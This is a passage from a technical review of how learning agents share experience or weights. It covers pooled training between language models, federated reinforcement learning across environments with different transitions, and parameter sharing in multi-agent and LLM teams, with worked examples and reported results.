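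The corrected method adjusts the average for each model's skill. Suppose one model solves 60% of a batch and its partner solves 30%. A common average of 45% would make the stronger model's attempts look better than usual and the weaker model's look worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore double the weaker model's rewards when calculating the stronger model's average, which gives 60%. They halve the stronger model's rewards when calculating the weaker model's average, which gives 30%.

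The method also gives more weight to attempts from stronger partners. It replaces the usual importance ratio with a per-token average, which keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large over a long answer, and it reduces the weight of attempts that the learner would have been unlikely to write. These adjustments limit the noise, but they correct only approximately for the difference between the learner's policy and its partner's.

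Doubling a model's own attempts barely changed its accuracy, so the gain from corrected pooling cannot come from extra data alone. In five repeated runs of the first pair, corrected pooling beat the doubled baseline by 2.8 and 2.9 points on 500 MATH problems. Training that pair with corrected pooling took 5 hours 31 minutes, compared with 4 hours 9 minutes for both models alone and 6 hours 44 minutes with doubled attempts.

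The weaker model, with 1.7 billion parameters, could still contribute useful attempts. It had a higher success rate than the 4-billion-parameter model on 8.4% of the training problems, though some of these must be due to chance because there were so few attempts at each problem.

The partner also had to keep learning. When Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model with a larger, untrained partner, it reached 45.2%, less than the 46.7% it achieved alone. The untrained partner scored 41.2%, so the smaller model had overtaken it by the end. Castagna describes the same problem with a teacher whose advice goes out of date.

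Both models gained in most of these pairings, but Blagoev and colleagues found that on problems unlike those in training, the stronger partner can still do worse than if it had trained alone. They trained their models on GSM8K and tested them on 500 MATH problems. The general 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% after training alone. It scored 54.0% after training with a smaller model, 52.0% with a programming specialist of its own size, and 51.3% with a copy of itself that trained only a small set of added weights.

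With 500 problems, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the smallest of these losses could be due to chance, although all three scores fell. The programming specialist improved from 47.8% when trained alone to 53.0% when trained with the general model. Each model kept its own weights throughout, whereas some other methods combine several specialists into one network.

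## One task in environments that behave differently

The same action can have different results for robots or drones in different environments. Two drones may have the same controls, map and reward for reaching a landing pad, but in different winds the same command takes them to different places. In MDP terms, they share states, actions and rewards but have different transition probabilities, so values that are correct for one drone can be wrong for the other. This problem doesn't arise when language models work on the same mathematics problem, because a correct solution from one model is also correct for another.

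In *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when such agents still average what they have learned. One motivating case is a smart home device whose maker wants a policy that works well in every household but cannot collect recordings for privacy reasons. Households respond differently to the same action, so each device learns in a different environment.

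### Averaging tables or policies

Jin and colleagues proposed two methods, QAvg and PAvg. In QAvg, a version of federated Q-learning, each agent updates every entry of its Q-table E times between averages. The agents use the exact transition probabilities of their environments, so the updates contain no sampling noise.

PAvg averages action probabilities instead of values. Each agent shifts its probabilities in the direction that most increases its own expected reward, then adjusts them so that they still add up to 1. After E of these updates, the server averages the agents' policies. If one drone turns left with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, both continue with 0.5.

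The simplest version of QAvg shows what the averaged table represents. If the learning rate is 1 and the agents average after every update, the shared value changes as follows:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

P̄ is the mean of the agents' transition probabilities, and the sum runs over all next states s′. A single agent would make the same update in an environment with transition probabilities P̄. If an action moves one drone left and another right, then in this averaged environment it moves a drone left or right with equal probability.

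Jin and colleagues prove that QAvg converges to the best Q-table for the averaged environment, whatever the number of local steps, if the learning rate falls over time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest error after t updates is at most

16 · γ · E / ((1 − γ)³ · (t + E))

With γ = 0.9 and four local steps, about 576,000 updates guarantee an error below 0.1. More local steps slow convergence but do not change the final table.

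### A route that exists in neither environment

The averaged environment can contain routes that no agent can take. Suppose two robots start in identical halls, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A safe action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A risky action may lead to a door with a goal worth 10 behind it. In environment 1, the risky action always leads to the door, but the door is shut. In environment 2, the door is open, but the risky action never leads to it. A failed attempt ends the episode with no reward.

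| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Averaged environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the risky action reaches the door | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of getting through the door | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the risky action | 0 | 0 | 2.025 |
| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the averaged environment, a robot reaches the goal a quarter of the time and collects the reward two steps after the start. The risky action is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.9² × 10 = 2.025. QAvg chooses it over the safe action, and both robots earn 0. Alone, each robot would have learned to take the safe reward of 1. This is negative transfer, and more training would not fix it, because QAvg has already converged to the table it is designed to find.

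This example shows that the first lemma in Jin and colleagues' analysis is false. Under the lemma, a policy's value in the averaged environment never exceeds the mean of its true values, but the policy of always taking the risky action has a value of 2.025 in the averaged environment and a true mean of 0.

The error is in the step of the proof that looks k steps ahead. The proof assumes that raising each transition matrix to the power k and then averaging never gives less reward than averaging the matrices first. The corresponding rule holds for positive numbers: the mean of 1² and 3² is 5, while the square of their mean is 4. It does not hold for matrices. For two steps,

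[(P₁ + P₂) / 2]² = (P₁² + P₁P₂ + P₂P₁ + P₂²) / 4

In each of the two mixed terms, one step happens in one environment and the next in the other. In P₁P₂, for example, the robot moves to the door in environment 1 and goes through it in environment 2.

The averaged environment can also give an action too low a value. Suppose both parts of the route work in environment 1 and neither works in environment 2. The risky action is then worth 8.1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, so its mean value is 4.05, but its value in the averaged environment is still 2.025.

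Jin and colleagues used the lemma to argue that QAvg finds the policy with the best guaranteed average. That argument fails, but their proof of convergence does not depend on the lemma.

The result also changes if the learning rate stays fixed. With a learning rate of 0.1 in the example with the shut door, the shared value of the risky action settles at these levels:

| Local steps between averages | Value of the risky action |
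|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.62 |

Between averages, the robot in environment 1 lowers its estimate of what lies beyond the door, which lowers the value of the risky action before the next average raises the estimate again. With 20 local steps, both robots correctly choose the safe reward. *Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that local updates leave federated Q-learning with a lasting bias when environments differ. Here the bias happens to help, because it moves the table away from a misleading answer. It also helps in the example where the whole route works in environment 1. Increasing the local steps from 1 to 20 in that example raises the value of the risky action from 2.03 to 3.43, closer to the true mean of 4.05.

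### Measuring how much the environments differ

To limit how misleading the average can be, Jin and colleagues define a measure of environment heterogeneity:

κ₁ = max Σ Σ |Pᵢ(s′ | s) − P̄(s′ | s)|

Each probability is that of moving from s to s′ under a given policy. The sums run over the environments i and the next states s′, and the maximum is over all states s and all policies. In the example with the shut door, the risky action reaches the door with probability 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the mean is 0.5. The probabilities of failing to reach it are 0 and 1, also with a mean of 0.5. Each of the four probabilities differs from its mean by 0.5, and these differences add up to κ₁ = 2.

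If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's value in the averaged environment differs from its true mean by at most

γ · κ₁ / (1 − γ)²

This result does not rely on the false lemma. Applying it to both QAvg's policy and the best common policy shows that QAvg loses at most twice this amount.

At γ = 0.9, the limit is 90 · κ₁. No value can exceed 10 with these rewards, so the limit is informative only if κ₁ is below about 0.11. The measure also sums differences over all agents, so duplicating every environment doubles it, even though the averaged environment stays the same.

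For PAvg, the corresponding measure is κ₂, the average distance between each agent's gradient and the group's mean gradient. Jin and colleagues state that after T updates, the gap between the best averaged policy so far and the best common policy is at most on the order of κ₂ + 1/√T. But their detailed proof bounds the square of the remaining gradient, which supports only a weaker bound on the order of √κ₂ + 1/T^(1/4) when both terms are small. Ignoring constants, the term that depends on training time would be 0.1 after 10,000 updates instead of 0.01. Under either bound, more training does not remove the term caused by differences between environments.

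The best common policy can depend on where the agents start, whereas in a single MDP some policy is best from every starting state. With several environments, there may be a state that only one agent reaches from the usual start, so the action there has to suit only that agent. If all the agents start in that state, the action has to suit all of them.

### Windy cliffs and robots with different legs

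Jin and colleagues tested both methods on groups of five environments. Each environment mixed a common set of transition probabilities with its own random set. The table shows scores in the common environment as the random sets were given more weight, averaged over 16,000 runs. One task used randomly generated MDPs. In the other, an agent crossed a 4 × 4 grid beside a cliff while wind pushed it towards the edge.

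| Agents' own share of the transition probabilities | Random MDPs, QAvg | Windy cliff, QAvg | Windy cliff, PAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.42 | 133.97 | 119.97 |
| 40% | 34.80 | 133.97 | 115.82 |
| 80% | 33.29 | 133.65 | 103.53 |

QAvg lost 6% on the random MDPs. On the windy cliff, it lost almost nothing, while PAvg lost 14%. Much of PAvg's loss probably comes from how it adjusts the probabilities, since a version that used softmax scored 133.59 at the highest setting. These scores measure how well averaging cancels out individual differences, but not whether each agent gained, because no agent was tested in its own environment.

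In another experiment, Jin and colleagues varied how often the agents averaged on the windy cliff. QAvg scored 129.55 with 1 to 16 local steps between averages, and 129.12 when the agents trained separately and averaged only once, at the end. PAvg scored up to 126.03 with regular averaging but only 90.92 when the agents averaged their finished policies. Averaging policies that follow different good routes can produce a bad route, which may take the agent off the cliff.

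Jin and colleagues also tested neural-network versions on four simulated control tasks. They varied the pole length in Cart Pole from 0.2 to 1.8 and gave simulated runners and hoppers different leg sizes. Sharing sped up learning in the agents' own environments. In 20 new environments for each task, the shared policies also did better than independently trained ones. Averaging can help when the differences between environments are moderate, even though the proven limits are too loose to predict this benefit.

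### When the best common policy needs chance or memory

QAvg always takes the action with the highest value, so it returns a deterministic policy. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* proves that in some cases no deterministic policy is the best for the group. The earlier example of the push door and the pull door shows why.

| Policy that both robots use | Reward at push door | Reward at pull door | Mean |
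|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin at every attempt | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Push first, then pull if that fails | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Tossing a coin helps because neither robot can then fail forever. Remembering the last attempt helps more because a robot can infer from a failed push which door it faces, which the observed state doesn't include. If only the agents' rewards differed, neither chance nor memory could improve the average, because the group's problem would be a single MDP.

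In the paper's example with γ = 0.9, each of two agents earns 10 per step forever after it takes the right action, which is different for each agent. The best deterministic policy averages 45, and choosing actions by coin toss averages 81.8. (The printed formula omits a factor of one half, which would make the second figure 73.6.) Another example proves that a policy with memory can beat every policy without it.

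These results favour methods that can learn random policies. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* analyses one such method, FedPG, in which each agent takes several gradient steps on a table of softmax scores and the server averages the scores. In two tests that required different agents to take opposite actions, FedPG learned better policies than federated Q-learning, averaged over four runs. When 30% of each agent's transition probabilities were its own, larger groups still learned in fewer updates per agent.

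The proofs are less informative about how well FedPG works in practice. One version assumes that the probability of a best action never gets too close to zero during training. Another removes this assumption by adding a bonus for randomness and raising very small probabilities to a minimum. For a test task with five states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a bonus weight of 0.05, that minimum is about 10 to the power of −287,000. The bound on the error caused by differences between environments is divided by the square of this number, so it is uninformative unless the environments are practically identical.

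### Federated SARSA and the cost of local steps

Unlike Q-learning, SARSA updates a value using the action the agent takes next, so it estimates how well the current policy works, including its random choices. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (Mangold, Berthier and Moulines, 2026) analyses a version in which all agents follow the same softmax policy during each round. Each agent takes H local steps, the server averages the agents' value estimates, and the average determines the next policy.

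If each round starts from the agents' long-run distribution over states, the expected squared error has a limit of this form:

start-up error + C₁ · η · τ / N + C₂ · η² · τ² + C₃ · η² · (H − 1)² · D²

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of agents, and τ is the mixing time. D measures how much the environments differ, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the task. The second term comes from random transitions and shrinks in proportion to the number of agents, as it does when their environments are identical. The third term does not shrink with more agents, so the speedup eventually stops.

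The last term is the bias from local steps. It is zero if the agents average after every step. When the number of local steps is large, doubling that number roughly quadruples the bias. A low enough learning rate makes the bias as small as desired, but the agents then need more rounds. D is zero if the transitions are identical, even if the rewards differ.

This error is the distance from the point where the agents' expected updates cancel out. That point generally differs from the solution for the averaged environment, because each agent's influence on a state's value depends on how often it visits that state. This difference would help in the example with the shut door. The robot in environment 2 never reaches the door, so only the robot in environment 1 would update the door's value, and it would learn that the door is shut. QAvg gets this example wrong because each robot also updates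 entries for states it can never reach.

Mangold and colleagues tested this with groups of 2 to 100 agents, split evenly between two random environments that each had ten states and three actions. Larger groups reached smaller errors. The bias remained small with 100 local steps, but with 10,000 it kept the estimates far from the averaged environment's solution, as the analysis predicted.

They also trained neural networks on identical copies of Cart Pole. Sharing made learning faster and steadier when the networks took a moderate number of local steps between averages. With too many local steps, rewards dropped immediately after each averaging.

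The proof covers a much narrower range of policies than these tests suggest. It requires every agent to keep visiting every state-action pair, so it doesn't cover the example with the shut door. It also requires the policy to respond very weakly to changes in value. In a task with ten states and three actions, the softmax formula would have to multiply each value by less than 1/14,400. With values up to 10, the most likely action would then be less than 0.1% more likely than the least likely one, so the agent would act almost at random. Mangold and colleagues note that such an assumption is standard for SARSA, which may not converge without it.

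The group's solution is also not necessarily right for each agent. In *Parameter-Free Federated TD Learning with Markov Noise in Heterogeneous Environments*, Naskar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) measured the error relative to each agent's own solution when the agents only evaluate a fixed policy. The main part of the error falls in proportion to 1/(N · T), where N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps, but a gap caused by the different environments remains. Suppose noise contributes 1/N to the error and the gap contributes 0.05. Going from 1 agent to 10 cuts the total from 1.05 to 0.15, but going from 10 to 100 cuts it only to 0.06.

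Naskar and colleagues use a learning rate that does not depend on unknown properties of the environments, which removes a practical difficulty. The agents communicate after every step, and the server keeps a running average of its estimates to reduce noise. But the proof assumes that, under the policy being evaluated, any move between states that is possible in one environment is possible in all of them, so it excludes cases where an action works for one agent but never for another.

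### Correcting the average

*Beyond Easy Clients* groups the remedies for differences between environments into regularisation, aggregation and personalisation. Regularisation keeps each agent's local updates close to the shared policy. Changes to aggregation give some agents more weight than others when the server averages. The paper's method for robot navigation accounts for the difficulty of each robot's environment and how much the robot has improved.

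Mangold and colleagues suggest adapting Scaffold, a correction used in other kinds of federated learning. Each agent estimates how its updates usually differ from the group's, then subtracts that difference during its local steps. The agents could then take more local steps without drifting as far apart.

Such corrections help the group find its common solution, but they don't give each agent its own policy. At the push and pull doors, the best common policy without memory still earns 9.1, while a robot with its own policy earns 10.

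### Fitting a shared policy to each environment

Jin and colleagues also proposed personalising the shared network by adding a short list of numbers, called an embedding, to each agent's input. The agents average all the other weights but keep their embeddings private. In the two-door example, the embedding could indicate which door the robot is facing, so the robot would not need a failed attempt to find out.

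Agents performed better on average in their own environments with embeddings than with a single shared policy. The method also helped in new environments, where the agent kept the shared weights and learned only a new embedding. Learning only the embedding worked better than adjusting the network as well. When there is little new data, changing a few numbers is less risky than changing thousands of weights. No proof supports the method, and it can work only if a few numbers capture what differs between environments, as a pole's length does in Cart Pole.

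A related approach shares most of a network but gives each agent its own final layer. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) uses this for agents with different transitions, and *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026) applies a similar idea to value estimates. Both rely on the agents sharing a small set of useful features. If ten shared features describe 1,000 states, each agent has to learn only ten weights instead of 1,000 values. *Exploration via Exploitation* reports that work of this kind has achieved linear speedups. If the agents do not share such features, the final layers cannot make up for what the shared part leaves out.

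Agents can also personalise their inputs. In *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity* (2026), each agent rescales its observations to suit its own environment. This could help if one robot usually moves at 1 metre per second and another at 5, because the shared network would receive inputs on a similar scale. But it would not help with the push and pull doors, because they look identical.

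Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, instead train a shared starting policy that each agent adapts with one gradient step of its own. They maximise

F(θ) = (1/n) · Σ Jᵢ(θ + α · ∇Jᵢ(θ))

Here θ is the shared weights, n is the number of agents, and Jᵢ is agent i's expected reward. ∇Jᵢ is that agent's gradient, and α controls the size of its step. The objective therefore measures how well each agent does after adapting the starting policy. As α approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary training of a shared policy.

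Suppose the shared starting policy for the two doors is a coin toss, with a softmax score of 0 for each action. This policy has an expected reward of 9.1 at either door. With α = 1, one exact gradient step raises the probability of the correct action from 50% to 84% and the expected reward to 9.8. The robot at the push door becomes more likely to push, and the robot at the pull door becomes more likely to pull. If the shared policy almost always pushed, the gradient at the pull door would be much smaller, and one step there would hardly change the policy.

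The method requires bounded rewards, a smooth policy and every agent's participation in every round, but it does not assume that the environments are similar. The proof shows that the group reaches a shared starting policy where small changes barely improve F. It does not show that this policy is the best one or that every agent does better than it would alone.

Beikmohammadi and colleagues found that the main practical obstacle was the computation needed to train the starting policy, because the agents must estimate how their gradients would change if the shared weights changed. Leaving out this estimate reduces the computation, but the agents can then stop at a point where F could still improve, with a remaining gradient proportional to α. In navigation tests, agents that had not taken part in training could adapt the shared policy with about a tenth of the data that independent training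 needed.

Differences between agents can also make exploration easier. *Exploration via Exploitation* studies agents with different rewards as well as different environments. Each agent follows the policy that looks best for its own rewards, without trying random actions to gather information. Because their rewards differ, the agents visit different states, and together they cover the states that each would otherwise have to reach by exploring.

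## Teammates that share one network but need different roles

Teammates can need different policies even when every command has the same effect for all of them. If two identical robots have to carry a long pipe, one must take the left end and the other the right. This differs from the case of two drones in different winds, which need different policies because the same command moves them differently.

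Researchers often train a whole team on one network. Each agent feeds the network its own observations and chooses its own action, but all the agents use the same weights. This parameter sharing reduces the practice a team needs. If ten agents play 1,000 episodes together, a shared network learns from 10,000 records, one per agent per episode, while each of ten separate networks learns from only 1,000. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes this as multiplying the size of the training batch by the number of matching agents. All the records come from the current policy, so an on-policy method can use them without importance ratios.

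*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared teams with and without parameter sharing across nine algorithms. On average, sharing raised returns in every environment except the matrix games, where the reward depends only on which combination of actions the agents pick. These average gains do not look statistically significant, but several individual gains do. The gains were larger where rewards were rarer, which makes sense because one agent's lucky discovery then trains the whole team.

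### Six agents that must split in half

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a matrix game to show how much sharing a policy can reduce a team's reward. An even number of agents each pick 0 or 1, once. The team earns 1 if the first half all pick 0 and the second half all pick 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. With separate policies, the team can earn 1 every time, because the first half can always pick 0 and the second half can always pick 1.

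If the agents share one policy and observe the same thing, they all pick 0 with the same probability θ. They also choose independently, so the expected reward is

2 · θ^(n/2) · (1 − θ)^(n/2)

The factor of 2 is there because two splits win. The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the best possible result is 2 · (1/4)^(n/2) = 2/2^n, which is 1/2 for two agents, 1/32 for six and 1/512 for ten. More training cannot improve on this, because agents with identical policies can do no better than if each tossed a coin.

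The loss is this large partly because the rules fix which agents belong to each half. If any three of the six agents could pick 0, then 20 of the 64 equally likely combinations would win, and the coin-tossing team would earn 31% of the best reward instead of 3%. The loss also depends on all the agents observing the same thing. If each observation included the agent's position, one network could give agents on the left one job and agents on the right another.

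### What an agent label changes

The usual fix is to add a label to each agent's observation, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the first of six agents. The network can then pick 0 for the first three labels and 1 for the others, which earns the full reward. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that labels let a team with fully shared weights converge to optimal policies.

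The agents still choose independently, so they can learn only one of the two winning splits. To use each split half the time, each agent would have to go back to tossing a coin. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested a game in which four agents must each pick a different number from 1 to 4. Of the 256 possible combinations, 24 win. Independent agents always settled on one of these. A policy that told each agent its predecessors' picks learned all 24, but it requires the agents to communicate at every step.

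Fu and colleagues also tested labels in a game where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait. A shared network without labels scored −0.64. Adding labels raised the score to −0.48, the best possible, and separate networks scored the same.

On harder tasks, labelled sharing can work much better than separate networks. The table shows the percentage of battles won in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. The figures are medians of six runs.

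| Battle | Shared, with labels | Shared, no labels | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 100.0 | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9 | 86.5 | 78.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| MMM2 (10 units of three types) | 90.6 | 92.3 | 13.0 |

The labelled network beat separate networks on all ten maps that Fu and colleagues tested. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) gives identical figures for both kinds of network, so the two papers report a single experiment, not independent results. Fu and colleagues suspect that ten separate networks have too many weights to train.

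In simulated football, separate networks did clearly better in three of six drills. They won 92% of easy counter-attacks, compared with 80% for a labelled network, and led by about 10 and 12 percentage points in the other two. Two more drills were nearly tied, and the labelled network won more often from corners. Fu and colleagues recommend always including a label and trying separate networks when the team is small.

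### Separate networks that learn from one another's steps

A team can also share its data but not its weights. In shared experience actor-critic (SEAC), which Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, each agent has its own policy network and its own value network. It trains on its own steps and on those of all its teammates. Agent i adjusts its policy to reduce this loss:

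loss(i) = −log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · δ(i) − λ · Σ ρ(k) · log πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) · δ(k)

ρ(k) = πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ)

δ(k) = rₖ + γ · Vᵢ(oₖ′) − Vᵢ(oₖ)

The sum runs over the teammates k. Teammate k observed oₖ, took action aₖ, received reward rₖ and then observed oₖ′. Vᵢ is agent i's value estimate, so δ(k) measures how much better the step turned out than agent i would have expected. The importance ratio ρ(k) corrects for the difference between agent i's policy and teammate k's, and λ sets the weight given to teammates' steps. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1.

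Suppose a teammate took an action with probability 0.4, and agent i would have taken it with probability 0.6. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the action turned out 0.8 better than expected, its weight in agent i's update is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC on tasks with rare rewards. In the predator-prey task, at least two of three predators had to reach the prey together. In the foraging tasks, some food took several agents to lift. Warehouse robots saw only the 3 × 3 square around them and earned 1 point for each requested shelf they delivered. In the StarCraft task, three marines received a reward only at the end of a battle, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The table shows average final returns over five runs.

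| Task | Independent learners | One shared network | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging, 3 agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Foraging, 2 agents, all food needs both | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 |

SEAC beat both alternatives on every task, although its marines learned to run away rather than win. The shared network also trained on every agent's data, so extra data alone cannot explain why SEAC beat it. But the agents using the shared network all followed the same policy, so these results do not show how SEAC compares with a labelled network.

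In the warehouse, SEAC's returns started to rise after roughly 1/N of the steps that N independent learners needed. Christianos and colleagues think the agents also benefited from improving at similar rates. Among independent learners, the first robot to master deliveries took most of the requests, leaving the others little to learn from. The extra updates added less than 3% to the running time on average.

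Most importance ratios stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so SEAC largely avoided the variance that can make another policy's data so harmful when training language models. However, the ratios do not correct for differences between the agents' environments. Each agent's teammates are part of its environment, and no two agents have exactly the same teammates. This difference should be small as long as the agents' policies are similar.

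Sharing every step can also keep agents from taking different roles. In the splitting game, for example, two agents might start by picking 0 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The second agent does better by picking 1, because its partner usually picks 0. If both learn independently, the second agent moves towards 1, the first then does better with 0, and they end up with a perfect split.

With SEAC at λ = 1, each agent learns equally from both agents' steps, so both probabilities move towards 1. Without SEAC's bonus for random behaviour, the average update becomes zero once the two probabilities add up to 1, at about 0.55 and 0.45. The pair then earns only about half the best reward. With λ below 1, each agent gives its own steps more weight, and the two can develop separate roles.

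### Sharing weights within groups

A restaurant run by robots would need cooks and waiters. The cooks could share one network and the waiters another, but somebody has to decide which robots should share. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) automated this decision in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*.

Before training, all the agents act at random and record their steps. An encoder network takes only an agent's ID number and turns it into a code of five numbers. A second network uses this code, along with the agent's observation and action, to predict the next observation and reward. The code can therefore improve the predictions only by capturing how that agent's rewards or transitions differ from the others'. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar codes, and each group then trains one shared network. This preparation needs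 far less data than the training.

In one test, agents had to move to a landmark of their own colour but could not see what that colour was. In another, warehouse robots earned rewards only for shelves of their own colour. The table shows each method's best average return, where higher is better.

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with labels | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
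| 15 agents, 3 colours | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours, different sensors | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| 16 warehouse robots, 2 colours | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Separate networks did well on the landmark tasks, where every step gave useful feedback, but learned almost nothing in the warehouse, where rewards were rare. Grouping did well on both, and with 30 agents it took about half the training time of separate networks. Grouping's lead over the labelled network on the StarCraft map was smaller than the variation between runs.

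The labelled network did poorly when there were many colours, even though the labels contained all the colour information it needed. Christianos and colleagues enlarged the network in proportion to the number of colours, but this did not solve the problem. They conclude that the agents interfere with one another's learning. An update that makes a red agent move left also changes the network's output for a blue agent, because the two inputs differ only in the label. *HyperMARL* (2024) finds that feeding labels and observations into the network together makes this interference worse. To reduce the interference, the paper uses a second network to generate separate policy weights for each agent from its label.

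Grouping has to separate agents that need different policies. In the warehouse, using too few groups lowered returns, while using too many did little harm. The method also cannot separate identical agents that need different roles. In the splitting game, all the agents have the same actions and, while they act at random, the same chance of a reward, so the method would put them in one group, with the same limit of 2/2^n. Hu and colleagues instead measure the differences between agents throughout training and regroup them each time, which could detect roles that emerge later.

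Agents can also share only part of a network. *SHRED* (2026) trains simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with a common perception network that feeds separate policy and value networks for each type. All three need to recognise the same road, but they move differently and have different rewards.

### Passing on only surprising steps

SEAC agents learn from every step their teammates take. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023) found that deep Q-learning agents did better when they shared only a few of their steps. Each agent compares the error in its value estimate at each new step with the errors at its last 1,500 steps. If the new error is among the largest 10%, the agent sends that step to all its teammates, who add it to their replay buffers unchanged.

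Selective sharing helped most clearly in Pursuit, a game in which several agents must surround a target from different sides. After 800,000 training steps, independent learners scored 181 and agents that shared selectively scored 455. Sharing everything gave slightly lower final scores than sharing nothing, and sharing a small random sample gave no significant gain. The best results came from sharing between 1% and 10% of steps.

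On Cart Pole, Souza and colleagues had also found that sharing random steps did not help, while choosing steps more carefully halved the practice needed. Their most successful method chose steps that the receiver lacked rather than steps that had surprised the sender.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' method did much better than full parameter sharing in Pursuit, about as well in a team battle, and worse in a game where the agents had to escape predators. SEAC scored below independent learners in Pursuit at 800,000 steps and took about 8 million steps to catch up. Unlike a shared network, selective sharing needs only a narrow communication channel between agents and no central trainer, which is a practical advantage.

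The sender's error only roughly indicates what its teammates need. Gerstgrasser and colleagues expect it to fail when agents are very different, and suggest using each receiver's error instead.

### Legs of one robot

Separate networks have a clearer advantage when each agent controls a different part of one robot. *Prism* (2026) uses a version of a simulated runner in which the front and hind legs have different jobs but receive the same observation of the whole body. Separate networks outperformed full sharing there. Prism's own method, which adapts one shared network to each agent's role with a learned mask, was competitive with the alternatives and often better.

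Kuba and colleagues used their own training method to compare shared and separate weights on robots divided into either two or six agents. Sharing weights led to worse final policies in both cases, and the gap was larger with six agents, as expected from the splitting game.

Separate networks can also fail because updates that would each raise the team's reward alone may lower it when made together. Suppose the reward is the product of two numbers, one chosen by each agent. The agents currently choose −0.25 and 0.25 on average, and each can move its average by up to 1. The first agent raises its average to 0.75 because its partner's is positive, while the second lowers its average to −0.75 because its partner's is negative. The expected reward falls from about −0.06 to about −0.56.

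Kuba and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents one after another. Once the first agent has moved to 0.75, the second does better by moving up to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

### Language models with different jobs

Developers face the same choice with teams of language models. If one agent writes a program and another tests it, developers can train a single set of weights for both jobs or a separate set for each. With a single set, the instructions for each job serve as the agent label. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of team on games, planning, programming and mathematics, and concluded that the better choice depends on the task.

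*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared shared and separate weights for a team in which one agent searches for information and the other writes the answer. Shared weights were slightly better early in training, but separate weights then overtook them, and the gap kept growing.

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares more broadly, across 36 combinations of team structure, model size, task and sharing method. Teams with separate weights nearly always learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. The table shows peak accuracy in percent on mathematics problems for teams in which three "voters" each answer and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers. In the last column, a model trained alone fills all four roles without team training.

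| Model size (parameters) | Shared weights | Separate weights per role | Trained alone, then used in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50 |
| 4 billion | 59.4 | 68.2 | 71 |

Zeng and colleagues ran each combination once and treated differences below about two points as ties. Even so, the largest model with shared weights scored almost 12 points lower than the model trained alone, which is negative transfer. Separate weights closed most of that gap but gave no clear gain over training alone at any model size.

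Joint training did help a different team, in which an evaluator could send answers back to a generator for another attempt. When the two had separate weights, the evaluator learned to return unfinished answers and the generator learned to complete them. At 1.7 billion parameters, this team reached 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for a single answer from a model trained alone. Some of the gain came from being allowed to write more, since a longer answer from a single model closed most of the gap at the two larger model sizes.

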